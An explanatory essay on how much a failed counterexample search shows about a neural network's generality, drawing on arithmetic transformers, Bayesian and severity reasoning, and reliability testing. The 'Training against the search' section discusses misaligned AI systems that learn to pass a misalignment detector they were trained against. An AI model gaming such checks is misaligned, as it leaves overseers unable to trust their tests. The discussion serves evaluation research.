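# What a neural network's survival of a strong counterexample search says about its generality

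## Networks, counterexamples and what a claim of generality says

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training program sets these weights, so nobody writes down the rule that turns inputs into outputs. The program runs the network on many examples and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to the right ones. The resulting function usually works, but its developers can't explain why. They therefore test it, sometimes by searching hard for inputs on which it fails. When such a search finds nothing, how far the result supports a claim of general competence depends first on what "general" means. Small networks that do arithmetic are useful for clarifying this because nobody disputes the right answers.

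Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to add two ten-digit numbers. It reads the digits of both numbers, then writes the sum from left to right, one digit at a time. Training took 40,000 steps of 64 new questions each, about 2.6 million in all, and the researchers enriched more than half of these questions with the kinds of case on which earlier networks had failed. They then tested the trained network on a million questions and found no wrong answers. There are 10^20 possible questions, so the test covered one in a hundred trillion of them. If the million were a fair random sample, the true error rate is below 3.69 per million with 95 per cent confidence, which would still allow up to about 370 trillion wrong answers.

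The claim that the network can add has several meanings, and the test supports some of them much better than others.

### Specifications and counterexamples

Calling an answer wrong requires a specification, an exact statement of the correct output for each input in a stated domain. For the adder, the domain is all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999, and the correct output is their sum in a fixed format. When Quirke and colleagues trained networks to subtract, an early version gave −000000 as the difference of two equal six-digit numbers, where the specification required +000000. Both outputs represent zero, but −000000 is an error because it doesn't match the specified format.

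A counterexample is an input in the stated domain on which the network's output violates the specification, so a wrong answer to an eleven-digit sum doesn't refute a claim about ten-digit sums. Sometimes the boundary of the domain is less obvious. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) describes a network that multiplied random 100-digit numbers with almost no errors and got 2 × 2 right, but failed when each 2 had a long row of zeros in front of it. Anyone who claims that this network multiplies 100-digit numbers has to specify whether shorter numbers padded with zeros to 100 digits count.

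### One procedure or many partial rules

A general algorithm is one procedure that gives the correct output on every input of the domain, for the same reason each time. Schoolbook addition, for example, adds the digits in each column and carries a one wherever a column reaches ten. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found small transformers that split this work between their layers. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second determines which columns receive a carry and applies it.

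The procedure that Quirke and colleagues extracted from their own networks is a little different, because those networks must write the leftmost digit first. Each column gets one of three labels: it never carries if its digits sum to 8 or less, always carries if they sum to 10 or more, and is open if they sum to 9, because it then carries only if the column to its right does. The first two labels are settled, and an open column takes the label of the nearest settled column to its right. The units column is always settled because no carry comes into it. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens both sum to 9 and are open. The units sum to 13, so all three columns carry and the answer, 1003, begins with a 1. The procedure is the same for any number of columns, and one short argument covers every case.

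A bag of heuristics is a collection of partial rules, each right on some inputs, which together cover most but perhaps not all of the domain. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reported one inside Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta. They gave it short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with all numbers between 0 and 1,000. They located the parts on which the answer depended by swapping the activity of one component at a time for its activity on a different prompt. About 200 neurons (single units of the network) in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of each layer, were enough to produce the right answers. Most of them respond to a crude numerical pattern. One neuron, for example, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of the numbers in that range. Several such neurons each slightly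 raise the score of 158, the correct answer to the prompt above, and their effects add up. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a recognisable type of heuristic. They had picked only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the mechanism could not have been identified from the answers alone.

The distinction between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm is not sharp. Column addition is itself a handful of rules, and enough heuristics, suitably combined, make a kind of algorithm. In the discussion around the forum post *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, one participant granted that the hypothesis makes few concrete predictions so far, and that it would be stronger with limits on what heuristics are and how they combine. One network may also contain both. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, researchers studied a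 transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board, but could not rule out that the network also contained a single succinct algorithm.

For someone hunting counterexamples, column addition differs from a bag of heuristics mainly in that one argument covers its whole domain. With a bag of heuristics, each region of the domain needs its own check that some rule applies there, and success in one region is little evidence of success in the next.

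### Four claims under one name

People who call a network general, or say that it "can add", may mean any of the following.

(1) The network has a low error rate on a stated distribution, meaning that the probability of a wrong output on an input drawn at random from that distribution is at most some small number ε.

(2) The network makes no error on a finite domain, such as all pairs of ten-digit numbers.

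(3) The network makes no error at any input size. Real machines run out of memory at some input size, so this claim is about what the network would compute with enough memory and numerical precision.

(4) The network computes its answers by a general algorithm.

A network that makes no errors at any size (3) also makes none on any finite part of the task (2), and therefore has a low error rate (1), with ε = 0, under every distribution over that part. The reverse implications don't hold. A low error rate guarantees that there are no errors only if ε is smaller than the probability of the least likely input. For ten-digit additions drawn uniformly, ε would have to be below 10^-20, which is far lower than any test by sampling can establish.

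In experiments by Price and colleagues, networks of a design called the Neural GPU got more than 99 per cent of long random additions right, even though a single wrong digit counted as a failure. But they typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places. In random binary numbers a carry travels k places with probability 2^-k, so a run of 20 turns up about once in a million, and random tests will hardly ever include one. Success up to one size also did not guarantee success beyond it. When the researchers added long carries to the 20-digit training questions, the networks usually handled a run of 20 carries but still failed on a run of 30.

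Later work has gone much further without completing that last step. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports perfect accuracy on long, symmetric sums of the kind that defeat the Neural GPU, as far as the researchers could test. For some tasks, hardware memory limited how far they could test. Passed tests cannot establish (3) without some further argument about the network.

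Researchers often state one claim and give evidence for another. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers, which checks each entry on 10,000 random pairs and ten hand-picked hard cases. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) calls a trained 57-weight entry's addition "perfect" because it answered all 10,010 correctly. Read literally, "perfect" means claim (2), but the results are evidence for claim (1) and for correctness on the ten hand-picked cases.

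### A lookup table and an adder that slips

A machine could store every ten-digit addition question in a table of 10^20 rows, with the correct sum beside each. It would satisfy (2) completely, but it wouldn't add. The rows are independent, so a misprint in one would leave the others unchanged, and a billion correct rows would be no reason to expect the next to be correct, except through what we know about the person who filled in the table.

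In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind to argue against the idea that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone. He argued that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet differ in their internal processing in a way that bears on whether they are intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence. An easy way to apply this reply to addition is to test an eleven-digit sum, for which the table has no row. But that test would not distinguish the table from a transformer built and trained for ten-digit questions, because the transformer may well fail too, whatever goes on inside it.

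The network's size is better evidence against a lookup table. Even at 64 bits each, Zarechnev's 57 weights hold fewer than 4,000 bits, too few to store a table of 10^20 sums. Quirke and colleagues make the same point about their networks of some ten million weights, since five-digit addition alone has ten billion questions and training used well under 1 per cent of them. Size doesn't rule out a bag of heuristics, though, because one can be compact and still cover nearly every case.

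If claim (3) were true of a network, the network could not work by looking up answers in a table, because a finite set of weights cannot hold a separate answer for each of infinitely many questions. It would have to reuse some procedure to compute them. It could still use more than one procedure, such as one method for numbers with an even number of digits and another for the rest, and always be right. So (3) makes (4) very plausible but does not strictly entail it.

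An adder might follow the column procedure on every sum but get the carry wrong in one column out of ten thousand, for reasons unrelated to the kind of sum. It would get about one in a thousand ten-digit sums wrong, nearly one in ten 1,000-digit sums, and nearly two in three 10,000-digit sums. Claims (2) and (3) are false of this adder, and (1) holds for short numbers but fails for long ones. Read strictly, (4) also fails, since a general algorithm carried out faultlessly would produce no errors. But the adder uses the right procedure and errs only in carrying it out. It can do every kind of sum, and "bag of heuristics" would be a poor description of it.

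One counterexample therefore refutes (2) and (3). It does not affect (1) unless the input is common, and it does not necessarily refute (4) if (4) is a claim about the procedure.

Something like the slipping adder may already exist. The twelve-digit network of Quirke and colleagues got three of its million questions wrong, but their automated search of its internal parts found the same arrangement (column sums, three-way labels, resolved carries) as in the networks with no recorded failure. All 27 of their accurate addition and mixed addition-and-subtraction networks had it. When they disabled everything outside the located parts of a five-digit network, it kept 94 per cent of its accuracy, or 62 per cent under a harsher form of the test. It kept none when they preserved an equally large random selection of parts instead. These results are more direct evidence about the procedure than a count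 of right answers. However, the deepest causal tests covered only four networks, of six and eight digits, and the search looked for an arrangement that the researchers had derived from networks of the same family. The number of failures alone also does not show whether the three errors were slips or signs of a rule that the network lacks.

### Gaps and isolated errors

A gap is a class of related inputs on which the network fails because it lacks a rule or concept that the task needs. An isolated error is a failure that doesn't belong to any such class, such as a rounding slip in an otherwise correct procedure.

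*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes how a one-layer network adds five-digit numbers. The network works out each answer digit independently, and it handles simple carries but not carries that cascade. Quirke and colleagues give a three-digit illustration, in which the procedure gets 045 + 046 right but gives 0901 for 555 + 446, when the sum is 1001. The units produce a carry, and the tens digit takes account of it and is correctly 0. But the hundreds digit depends only on whether the tens column produces a carry unaided, and 5 + 4 does not. When Quirke and colleagues retrained a network of this kind, it failed on 12,621 questions in a million, so it was right almost 99 per cent of the time despite lacking a rule for cascading carries.

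Failures of this sort cluster on particular kinds of input. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), networks had to add 20-digit numbers, which were longer than those in their training, and almost all the failures were on sums with at least three carries, two or more of them in a row. This clustering indicates a gap in what the networks learned rather than random errors, even though the wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits.

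The multiplication failures that Price and colleagues found are harder to explain. When long rows of zeros preceded the digits, one network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits. Networks trained from different random starting points failed on different pairs, so combining the outputs of several networks would remove the problem. All of them failed on long carries. An error that changes with retraining probably comes from the accidents of one training run, while an error that appears in every run is more likely to come from the design or the training questions. This distinction is a matter of degree, though, and accident may not fully explain 38 failures out of 100.

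A more direct way to check whether a single counterexample reflects a gap or an isolated error is to vary it. If the network fails on 555 + 446, one can try 5,555 + 4,446, or other digits that also sum to 9 in the middle columns. The network will keep failing on these variations if it has a gap, but will get them right if the error is isolated. Repeating the same question doesn't help, because a network with fixed weights and no random choice among outputs will make exactly the same mistake.

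An isolated error shows little more than that the error rate is above zero. A gap shows that the network is missing a rule, which counts directly against (4). Anyone who understands the gap can also produce failures at will, however rare they are in random tests. Likewise, a search that finds nothing is more interesting as evidence that there are no gaps than as evidence that there are no errors.

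### Must general intelligence be free of error?

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, take the demand for zero errors further than anyone above. They distinguish statistical learning, which aims at a small average error over inputs drawn from one distribution, from exact learning, which aims at a correct output on every input. The first goal corresponds to claim (1), and the second to claim (2) or (3), depending on the domain. They take the term "exact learning" from Dana Angluin's work of the 1980s. The two goals coincide only if the average error must be small under every possible distribution, because for any input where the network fails, some distribution puts all its weight on that input.

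In their simplest example, György and colleagues consider two rules for comparing a pair of m-bit numbers. One rule outputs 1 if the left number is greater than or equal to the right, the other only if it is strictly greater. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which for random pairs happens with probability 2^-m, or about once in four billion for 32-bit numbers. A learner that has seen no pair of equal numbers cannot tell which rule produced its examples. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than 2^(m−1) random examples, here about two billion, every learning method fails to identify at least one of the two rules with probability at least 1/4. By contrast, the number of examples needed for a low average error grows only polynomially with the number of bits for rules of this simple type.

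From this they argue that general intelligence needs exact learning, because one wrong step can invalidate a deduction and no one knows in advance the distribution of questions a general system will face. They blame statistical training for the failures that others had documented in leading models on counting, simple ciphers and sums with one addition and one multiplication. They grant that newer models often fix the reported failures, but doubt that the fixes address the underlying problem, since people keep finding new failures of the same kind. In their own experiment, they trained a network to write out its steps in small logic problems. It scored 1.0 on problems generated like its training set and 0.999 on problems generated another way, and they count even this as falling short of exact learning.

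They do not discuss the obvious objection that people slip too. Someone who has mastered column addition will get a long sum wrong now and then, and nobody concludes that this person cannot add or lacks general intelligence. If general intelligence required getting every input right, no human would have it. Human general intelligence looks much more like (4) with slips, which people correct by checking their work or using a calculator.

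How much the repairs achieve depends on the kind of error. Suppose an adder gets one sum in a thousand wrong and can be run twice with independent errors, perhaps by swapping the two numbers. Both runs will then be wrong on about one sum in a million, and a disagreement between them exposes most of the other errors. This check doesn't help the one-layer network, whose procedure still gives 0901 when the numbers are swapped to 446 + 555. A calculator would fix both kinds of error if another part of the system sent it the right question. György and colleagues discuss such tools, and their doubts are persuasive here because a learned component still has to translate the problem into formal language. They cite one translator that was correct on 76 per cent of problems like those in its training and on 46 per cent of others.

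Exactness on every input is too strict a condition for general intelligence, and the absence of gaps is closer to what people mean by the term. Exactness is easier to defend as an engineering aim. György and colleagues point out that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable where the outcome could be catastrophic. The slipping adder, which gets most 10,000-digit sums wrong, shows how quickly small slips add up when a task has many steps and nobody checks them.

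## How a failed search changes the probability of a hidden gap

A search fails when it ends without finding a counterexample. Anyone who concludes from a failed search that the network is generally competent relies on four premises, usually without stating them.

(a) The specification is clear, and the searchers recognise an error when they see one.

(b) The search would probably have found a gap if there were one.

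(c) A gap was not close to certain beforehand.

(d) A network without gaps is generally competent.

A clear specification can still be a bad one. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents write programs that check the output of other, untrusted programs. The developers tested their own safeguards by planting defects. Seven of these were vacuous tests, which pass without testing anything, and the safeguards missed all seven until the developers added a check for vacuity. The developers also considered a backdoor that the specification permits, and concluded that only a review of the specification would catch it. This is hardly a problem for addition, but it is for language models, because their specification is often a scoring rule that somebody chose. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that when people test a model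 by trying to provoke harmful output, a stricter scoring rule changes the measured harm rate without any change in the model.

The main objection to (b) is that people search where they expect to find gaps, but developers tend to repair the gaps they expect, so the ones that remain are mostly those nobody thought of. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended searching where faults are expected. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, quotes his view that observations support a theory only if they come from serious attempts to refute it, especially from "trying to find faults where these might be expected".

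One argument against (c) is that training rewards accuracy on the training questions, so a rare kind of input has almost no effect on the weights. A network with a huge domain may therefore be almost certain to have a gap somewhere. For example, anyone who knew how the Neural GPU networks failed on long carries would expect a gap in another such network before searching it.

The slipping adder, which has every rule, is a counterexample to (d) if competence must include long tasks. This limits the conclusion to tasks that are short enough or that somebody checks, but the rest of the argument still holds.

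Premises (b) and (c) are matters of degree, and a little probability theory shows how they combine.

### The formula

The power of a search is the probability that it finds a counterexample if the network has a gap. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 networks have a gap and that the search has a power of 0.9. The search exposes 810 of the 900 and misses 90. The 100 networks without a gap also survive, so 90 of the 190 survivors have a gap. A failed search therefore lowers the probability of a gap from 0.9 to 90/190, or about 0.47.

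In general, a network has a gap and survives with probability p(1 − s), and has no gap and survives with probability 1 − p. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

P(gap, given a failed search) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

| Probability of a gap before (p) | Power (s) | Probability of a gap after | Likelihood ratio, 1/(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 10 |
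| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 1.1 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result from a network without a gap, divided by the probability of one from a network with a gap. Multiplying the prior odds of no gap by this ratio gives the new odds. With p = 0.9, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and a ratio of 10 makes the new odds 10 to 9.

The formula assumes that a network without a gap always survives, but searchers may find an isolated error and mistake it for a gap. Kaur accounts for these false alarms with two rates, the probability that a search reports a failure in a bad model (q₁) and in an acceptable one (q₀). If the search reports no failure, the likelihood ratio in favour of the acceptable model is (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the ratio is 9. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, it is only 1.5, because the search reports failures in acceptable models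 almost as often as in bad ones. Researchers can keep q₀ low by varying each counterexample to rule out isolated errors.

By this arithmetic, absence of evidence is evidence of absence, although often very weak evidence. The philosopher Elliott Sober has used fossils to examine the slogan that denies this. If finding an intermediate form between two species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then looking for one and not finding it must be at least slight evidence against it. The two results can differ enormously in strength. One reproducible failure on a whole class of sums proves that an adder has a gap, while a search with a power of 0.3 that finds no gap only lowers the probability of a gap from 0.9 to 0.86.

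Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the stricter view that absence of evidence counts only when one would strongly expect to find something. He argues that researchers who study the deep past use absence of evidence all the time, although they rarely have such expectations. He defends the practice because it gives them a scaffold for investigating auxiliary hypotheses. His argument supports running even a weak search on a network, since a failed search leads researchers to ask why it might have missed a gap, but it doesn't justify putting the probability of a hidden gap below 0.86.

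### Power against which gap?

A search may be very good at finding one kind of gap and unable to find another, so a value for its power, s, means little unless we specify the kind of gap.

Suppose that, of 1,000 networks trained to add, 400 fail on short chains of carries, 100 fail only on long chains, and 500 have no gap. A search tests only short chains and exposes 90 per cent of the networks that fail on them. The survivors are 40 networks with the short-chain gap, all 100 with the long-chain gap, and the 500 with no gap. About 22 per cent of the survivors therefore have a gap, but assuming that the search exposes 90 per cent of both kinds would give an estimate of only 9 per cent. The probability of a long-chain gap rises from 10 per cent to nearly 16, because the search removed only networks with the short-chain gap.

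The choice of comparison can also make a weak test look overwhelming. A hundred correct answers to random questions are about 10^30 times more probable from a perfect adder than from one that fails on half of all questions, but only 1.0001 times more probable than from an adder that fails once in a million. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, uses the term "fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism" for the general mistake of taking data as good evidence for a claim because they fit it much better than one rival, when there are other alternatives. In her example, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, and so favours "90 per cent of swans are white" over it by an infinite factor, but does almost nothing to rule out the hypothesis that 30 per cent are white.

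### Searching twice

One failed search with a power of 0.9 lowers the probability that a network has a gap from 0.9 to 0.47. Suppose a second team searches with the same power, and its misses are independent of the first team's. Out of 1,000 such networks, 90 defective ones survive the first search, and the second search exposes 81 of them. That leaves 9 defective networks among 109 survivors, so the probability of a gap falls to 0.08. The two searches together have a power of 0.99.

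If the second team repeats the first search, with the same blind spots, it misses the same 90 defective networks and the probability stays at 0.47. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If the second search catches half of what the first one missed, 45 of the 145 surviving networks are defective, and the probability is 0.31. The relevant number is therefore the second search's power against gaps that the first one missed. Its power measured without regard to the first search can be very misleading.

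Counting individual attempts leads to the same error. In an adaptive campaign, an expert chooses each input based on the previous answers. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts as one trial because they depend on one another. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Even a fixed list of questions usually contains families of near-copies. Kaur applies a standard correction for this, dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation of results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 questions are equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

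### Training against the search

The value of s also depends on the network's history. If developers run a search, add the failures to the training questions and repeat until the search finds nothing, the network will pass that search whether or not it has a gap. The search's power against this network is then close to zero, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example involving misaligned AI systems, whose aims differ from what their developers intended. Developers have a list of training methods, 90 per cent of which produce a misaligned system, and a test that correctly classifies 90 per cent of aligned systems and 90 per cent of misaligned ones. If they use the test only at the end and discard every system that fails, 90 misaligned and 90 aligned systems out of 1,000 pass, so a survivor has a 50 per cent chance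 of being aligned. If they instead penalise failures on the test during training, a misaligned system may need only a small change to its weights to pass. The post then puts the probability of alignment at about 10 per cent, the same as with no test at all. Unlike the 50 per cent, which follows from the set-up, this figure is a judgement about how training would proceed, as the post acknowledges.

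It compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a phrase. The other puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, and the first passer-by uses a chatbot to translate the phrase.

Training on failures may still repair the gap and so lower p, but passing the search is not evidence that the repair worked. For example, a search limited to runs of 20 carries would have found little wrong with the Neural GPU networks trained on such runs, although the gap was still there. Go programs that their developers retrained against one kind of attack are another example. Checking whether a repair worked requires a search that played no part in the training.

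*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects to a blanket rule against training on tests because ordinary training objectives are already correlated with many of the properties developers want to measure, and some tests are more useful for training than for later measurement. But it also says that what developers leave out of training determines what they can measure afterwards. This seems right, and it means developers have to choose between training on a test and keeping it for measurement.

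The point holds even if we don't assign probabilities to gaps. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) states a minimal rule that people aren't taking evidence seriously if they would have found a way for the hypothesis to pass even if it were false. It adds that sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough.

### Corroboration, and claims about infinitely many inputs

Popper would have rejected the formula altogether. He held that nobody can verify a theory, but that it can be "corroborated" by withstanding tests. He thought we should ask which tests a theory has withstood, not how probable it is, and he cared more about how severe the tests were than how many there were. On this view, a few sums chosen for their long carries can corroborate an adder more than a million random ones.

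He also argued, in the appendices to his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that a universal law has a logical probability of zero in an infinite universe, which would make the formula useless. The claim that a network makes no error at any input size is universal in this sense. If its probability is zero, then p = 1, and the formula still gives 1 after any number of failed searches whose power is below 1.

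*Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws* disputes that two of the three assumptions behind Popper's main argument are generally valid. One way to arrive at zero probability for a law is to treat its instances as independent. If each has some fixed probability below 1 of holding, the probability that all of them hold shrinks towards zero as their number grows. Independence is a bad assumption for networks. Under it, even the finite claim about ten-digit sums would almost certainly be false, since a one-in-a-billion chance of error on each of 10^20 questions gives an expected hundred billion errors. The assumption suits a lookup table, but if an adder follows the column procedure, that one procedure makes all its answers right, and there is nothing odd about giving that possibility a probability of 0.1 or 0.5.

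*Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) shows that Popper's own formula for degrees of corroboration cannot be applied if universal statements have probability zero.

### Well tested or probably true

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has turned Popper's idea into a statistical one. She argues that data warrant a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. That probability is the severity of the test, and it depends on the claim as well as the test. In her running example, a hundred measurements of water temperature average 152 degrees, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true mean is above 151 passes with severity 0.84, while the claim that it is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16.

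Mayo (2004) applies the same idea to errors. If a test does not detect an error, that indicates the error is absent, provided the test would very probably have detected it had it been present. When a search finds nothing, the claim "no gap of this kind" therefore passes with severity s. The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of Mayo's book of that title, notes that severity and power are related but not the same. They differ when a network can pass despite a few failures, because power depends on the pass mark, while severity depends on how many failures the search found.

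So the two accounts use the same number but can give different verdicts. If p = 0.9 and s = 0.9, "no gap" has passed a test with severity 0.9, which on Mayo's account is a fairly good indication that the network has none. For the Bayesian, a gap is still about as likely as not. If p = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the Bayesian is 99 per cent sure that there is no gap, while on Mayo's account the claim has hardly been tested. The Bayesian can accept that the test was weak, since nearly all the confidence was there before the search and the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. Both sides agree about how much the search contributed, but disagree about whether to report that or the probability of a gap.

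There is a deeper disagreement about selection. Suppose a laboratory trains twenty networks, runs a search with a power of 0.9 on each, and publishes only the one that survives. Even if all twenty have gaps, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will survive and can be published. Mayo counts such selection against the claim, and objects that a Bayes factor (the likelihood ratio used as a test) is unaffected by it. The ratio for the published network is indeed still 10.

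Who is right depends on what the twenty networks have in common. If each had a gap independently with probability 0.9, 47 per cent of survivors would have one, however many other networks the laboratory discarded. But according to a comment under the post on misalignment detectors, training ideas probably succeed or fail together. The same must hold for networks from one training recipe. A recipe that always leaves a gap would produce about two survivors in twenty, and one that leaves a gap half the time would produce about eleven. One survivor in twenty therefore suggests a recipe that nearly always leaves a gap. A Bayesian who knows about the nineteen failures will raise p and come close to Mayo's verdict, but a reader who hears only about the survivor can't make this adjustment.

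### Are the priors arbitrary?

Critics often object that p in the Bayesian calculation is a guess. The simplest answer is to report the likelihood ratio, 1/(1 − s), separately and let readers supply their own p. With a ratio of 10, a reader who began at 0.5 ends at 0.09, one who began at 0.9 ends at 0.47, and one who began at 0.99 ends at 0.91. Only a reader who began above about 0.91 still thinks a gap is more likely than not. Kaur also wants evaluators to publish the ratio as a number, together with the two rates used to calculate it.

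This still leaves some guesswork. A single value of s for "any gap" is an average over kinds of gap, weighted by their prior probabilities. Using a separate ratio for each kind avoids the averaging but doesn't cover kinds that nobody listed. The search's power also needs measuring, usually on networks with known gaps.

Sometimes p can be based on a frequency rather than on opinion. Mayo generally assigns no prior probabilities to hypotheses, but she makes an exception when the unknown quantity itself varies at random with some frequency. A network drawn from many trained with the same recipe could be such a case, because researchers can train a hundred of them and count the gaps they know how to find.

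The required ratio depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing a bad model is L times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the odds of a gap must fall to 1 to L or lower before release. With L = 100 and even starting odds, the required ratio is 100, which two failed searches of power 0.9 provide if their misses are independent. With the same L but a starting probability of p = 0.9, the required ratio is 900, which takes three such searches.

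## What error-free random testing shows

Researchers usually have to measure the power of a search, but for random testing they can calculate it. Suppose a network fails on a fraction ε of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution. The network handles each input correctly with probability 1 − ε, and all n correctly with probability (1 − ε)^n. The power of the test is therefore 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

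### The rule of three

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test without errors. By the usual convention, the limit is the value of ε at which a clean result would have had a probability of only 5 per cent, so (1 − ε)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε, and so ε ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand random tests without an error put the limit at 0.3 per cent, and a million put it at 3 per million. (The figure of 3.69 per million for the ten-digit adder of Quirke and colleagues is a little higher because it belongs to a two-sided interval, which allows a clean result a probability of only 2.5 per cent.)

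The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5 per cent of sets of n random tests would find no failures. It is not the probability that this particular network's failure rate is below the limit, which requires a prior. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine the results of random tests with information about the inputs and prior assumptions about the failure rate. The simplest such calculation assumes that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing. After n tests without a failure, the expected failure rate is then 1/(n + 2), and the 95 per cent limit is again close to 3/n.

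This prior gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so under it no amount of testing can make a perfect network probable. Someone who thinks the network may follow a general algorithm could put half the prior on zero and spread the other half evenly. A thousand clean tests then raise the probability of perfection to 99.9 per cent, which is far too high. The even spread causes this, because it gives only a millionth of its weight to failure rates below one in a million, although one would expect failures to be rare in a well-trained network. *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure* examines the choice of prior in Miller's model, which matters a lot when there are so few failures.

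### Failure rates too low to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli asked how much testing it would take to show that software is safe enough to control an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. A typical requirement is a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, it would take 1.14 million years on average to see one failure when testing a single copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

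Repairing bugs as they are found doesn't shorten the testing enough. In an earlier experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, a system taking ten inputs a second would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years.

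Most of these figures assume that a test takes as long as real use. Butler and Finelli accept that a slow system is easier to test if testers can run it faster than it runs in use. If the system gets one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.32 years. Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic and argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that testers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

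Small networks that do arithmetic are close to the favourable case, since an ordinary program can check each answer. At a million sums a second, the three billion tests needed for a limit of one in a billion would take 50 minutes. But showing that a ten-digit adder makes no errors at all would take 3 × 10^20 random tests, or about 9.5 million years at the same speed. That is three times the number of possible questions, so it would be quicker to test every question once.

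### Where the failures are

The rule of three gives an upper limit on how many inputs a network fails on, but it doesn't identify those inputs. Random tests are very good at finding common gaps. For example, the one-layer adder could not cascade carries, and a thousand random questions would have had only about a three-in-a-million chance of missing that gap.

A ten-digit adder might fail only when a carry starts in the units and runs through all the other digits. The units must sum to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits. Each of the other nine columns must sum to exactly 9, which happens for 10 of the 100. The probability that a random input causes the failure is therefore 0.45 × (0.1)^9 = 4.5 × 10^-10.

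A million random pairs therefore have about a 0.05 per cent chance of including one such question, so an error-free result is practically no evidence against the gap. The tester would need about 6.7 billion random pairs for a 95 per cent chance of including one. But the adder gets 45 billion questions wrong, and anyone who thinks of long carries can find one immediately, such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445.

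The limit of 3 per million is still correct for this adder on sums drawn uniformly at random, but people don't choose their sums that way. For example, checking that two percentages add up to 100 produces a long carry. In 62.35 + 37.65, the carry runs through every column.

The Neural GPU networks of 2016 had gaps of this kind. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder from 1,121 random starting points and recorded the length of carry at which each network began to fail more than half the time. That length was between seven and nine digits for 94 per cent of the networks. Nearly all the others reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. A carry passes through seven further columns in only about four of every million random 100-digit sums, so a test of a thousand sums would almost always miss the problem.

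The multiplication networks, which failed on some small numbers padded with zeros, also did badly on other highly symmetric cases. A network with an error rate below 1 per cent on random 100-digit numbers failed far more often when the product was a 1 followed by 100 zeros, or a row of 100 nines. With 99 zeros in front of each digit, 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 came out right, but 2 × 1, 2 × 2, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 came out wrong. A random pair of 100-digit numbers has this padded form once in 10^198, so a random test will effectively never include one.

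Random testing is even less informative when the network was also trained on random questions. A kind of sum that turns up once in a billion questions will probably be missing from both the training and the tests, so the gaps that remain after training are mostly ones that random tests can't find.

### Estimating what the tests have not reached

Software testers can estimate how much their tests have left unexplored. They sort the inputs into kinds, count the kinds that have come up exactly once, and divide by the number of inputs. The result estimates the probability that the next input will be of a new kind. I. J. Good published the method and credited it to Alan Turing.

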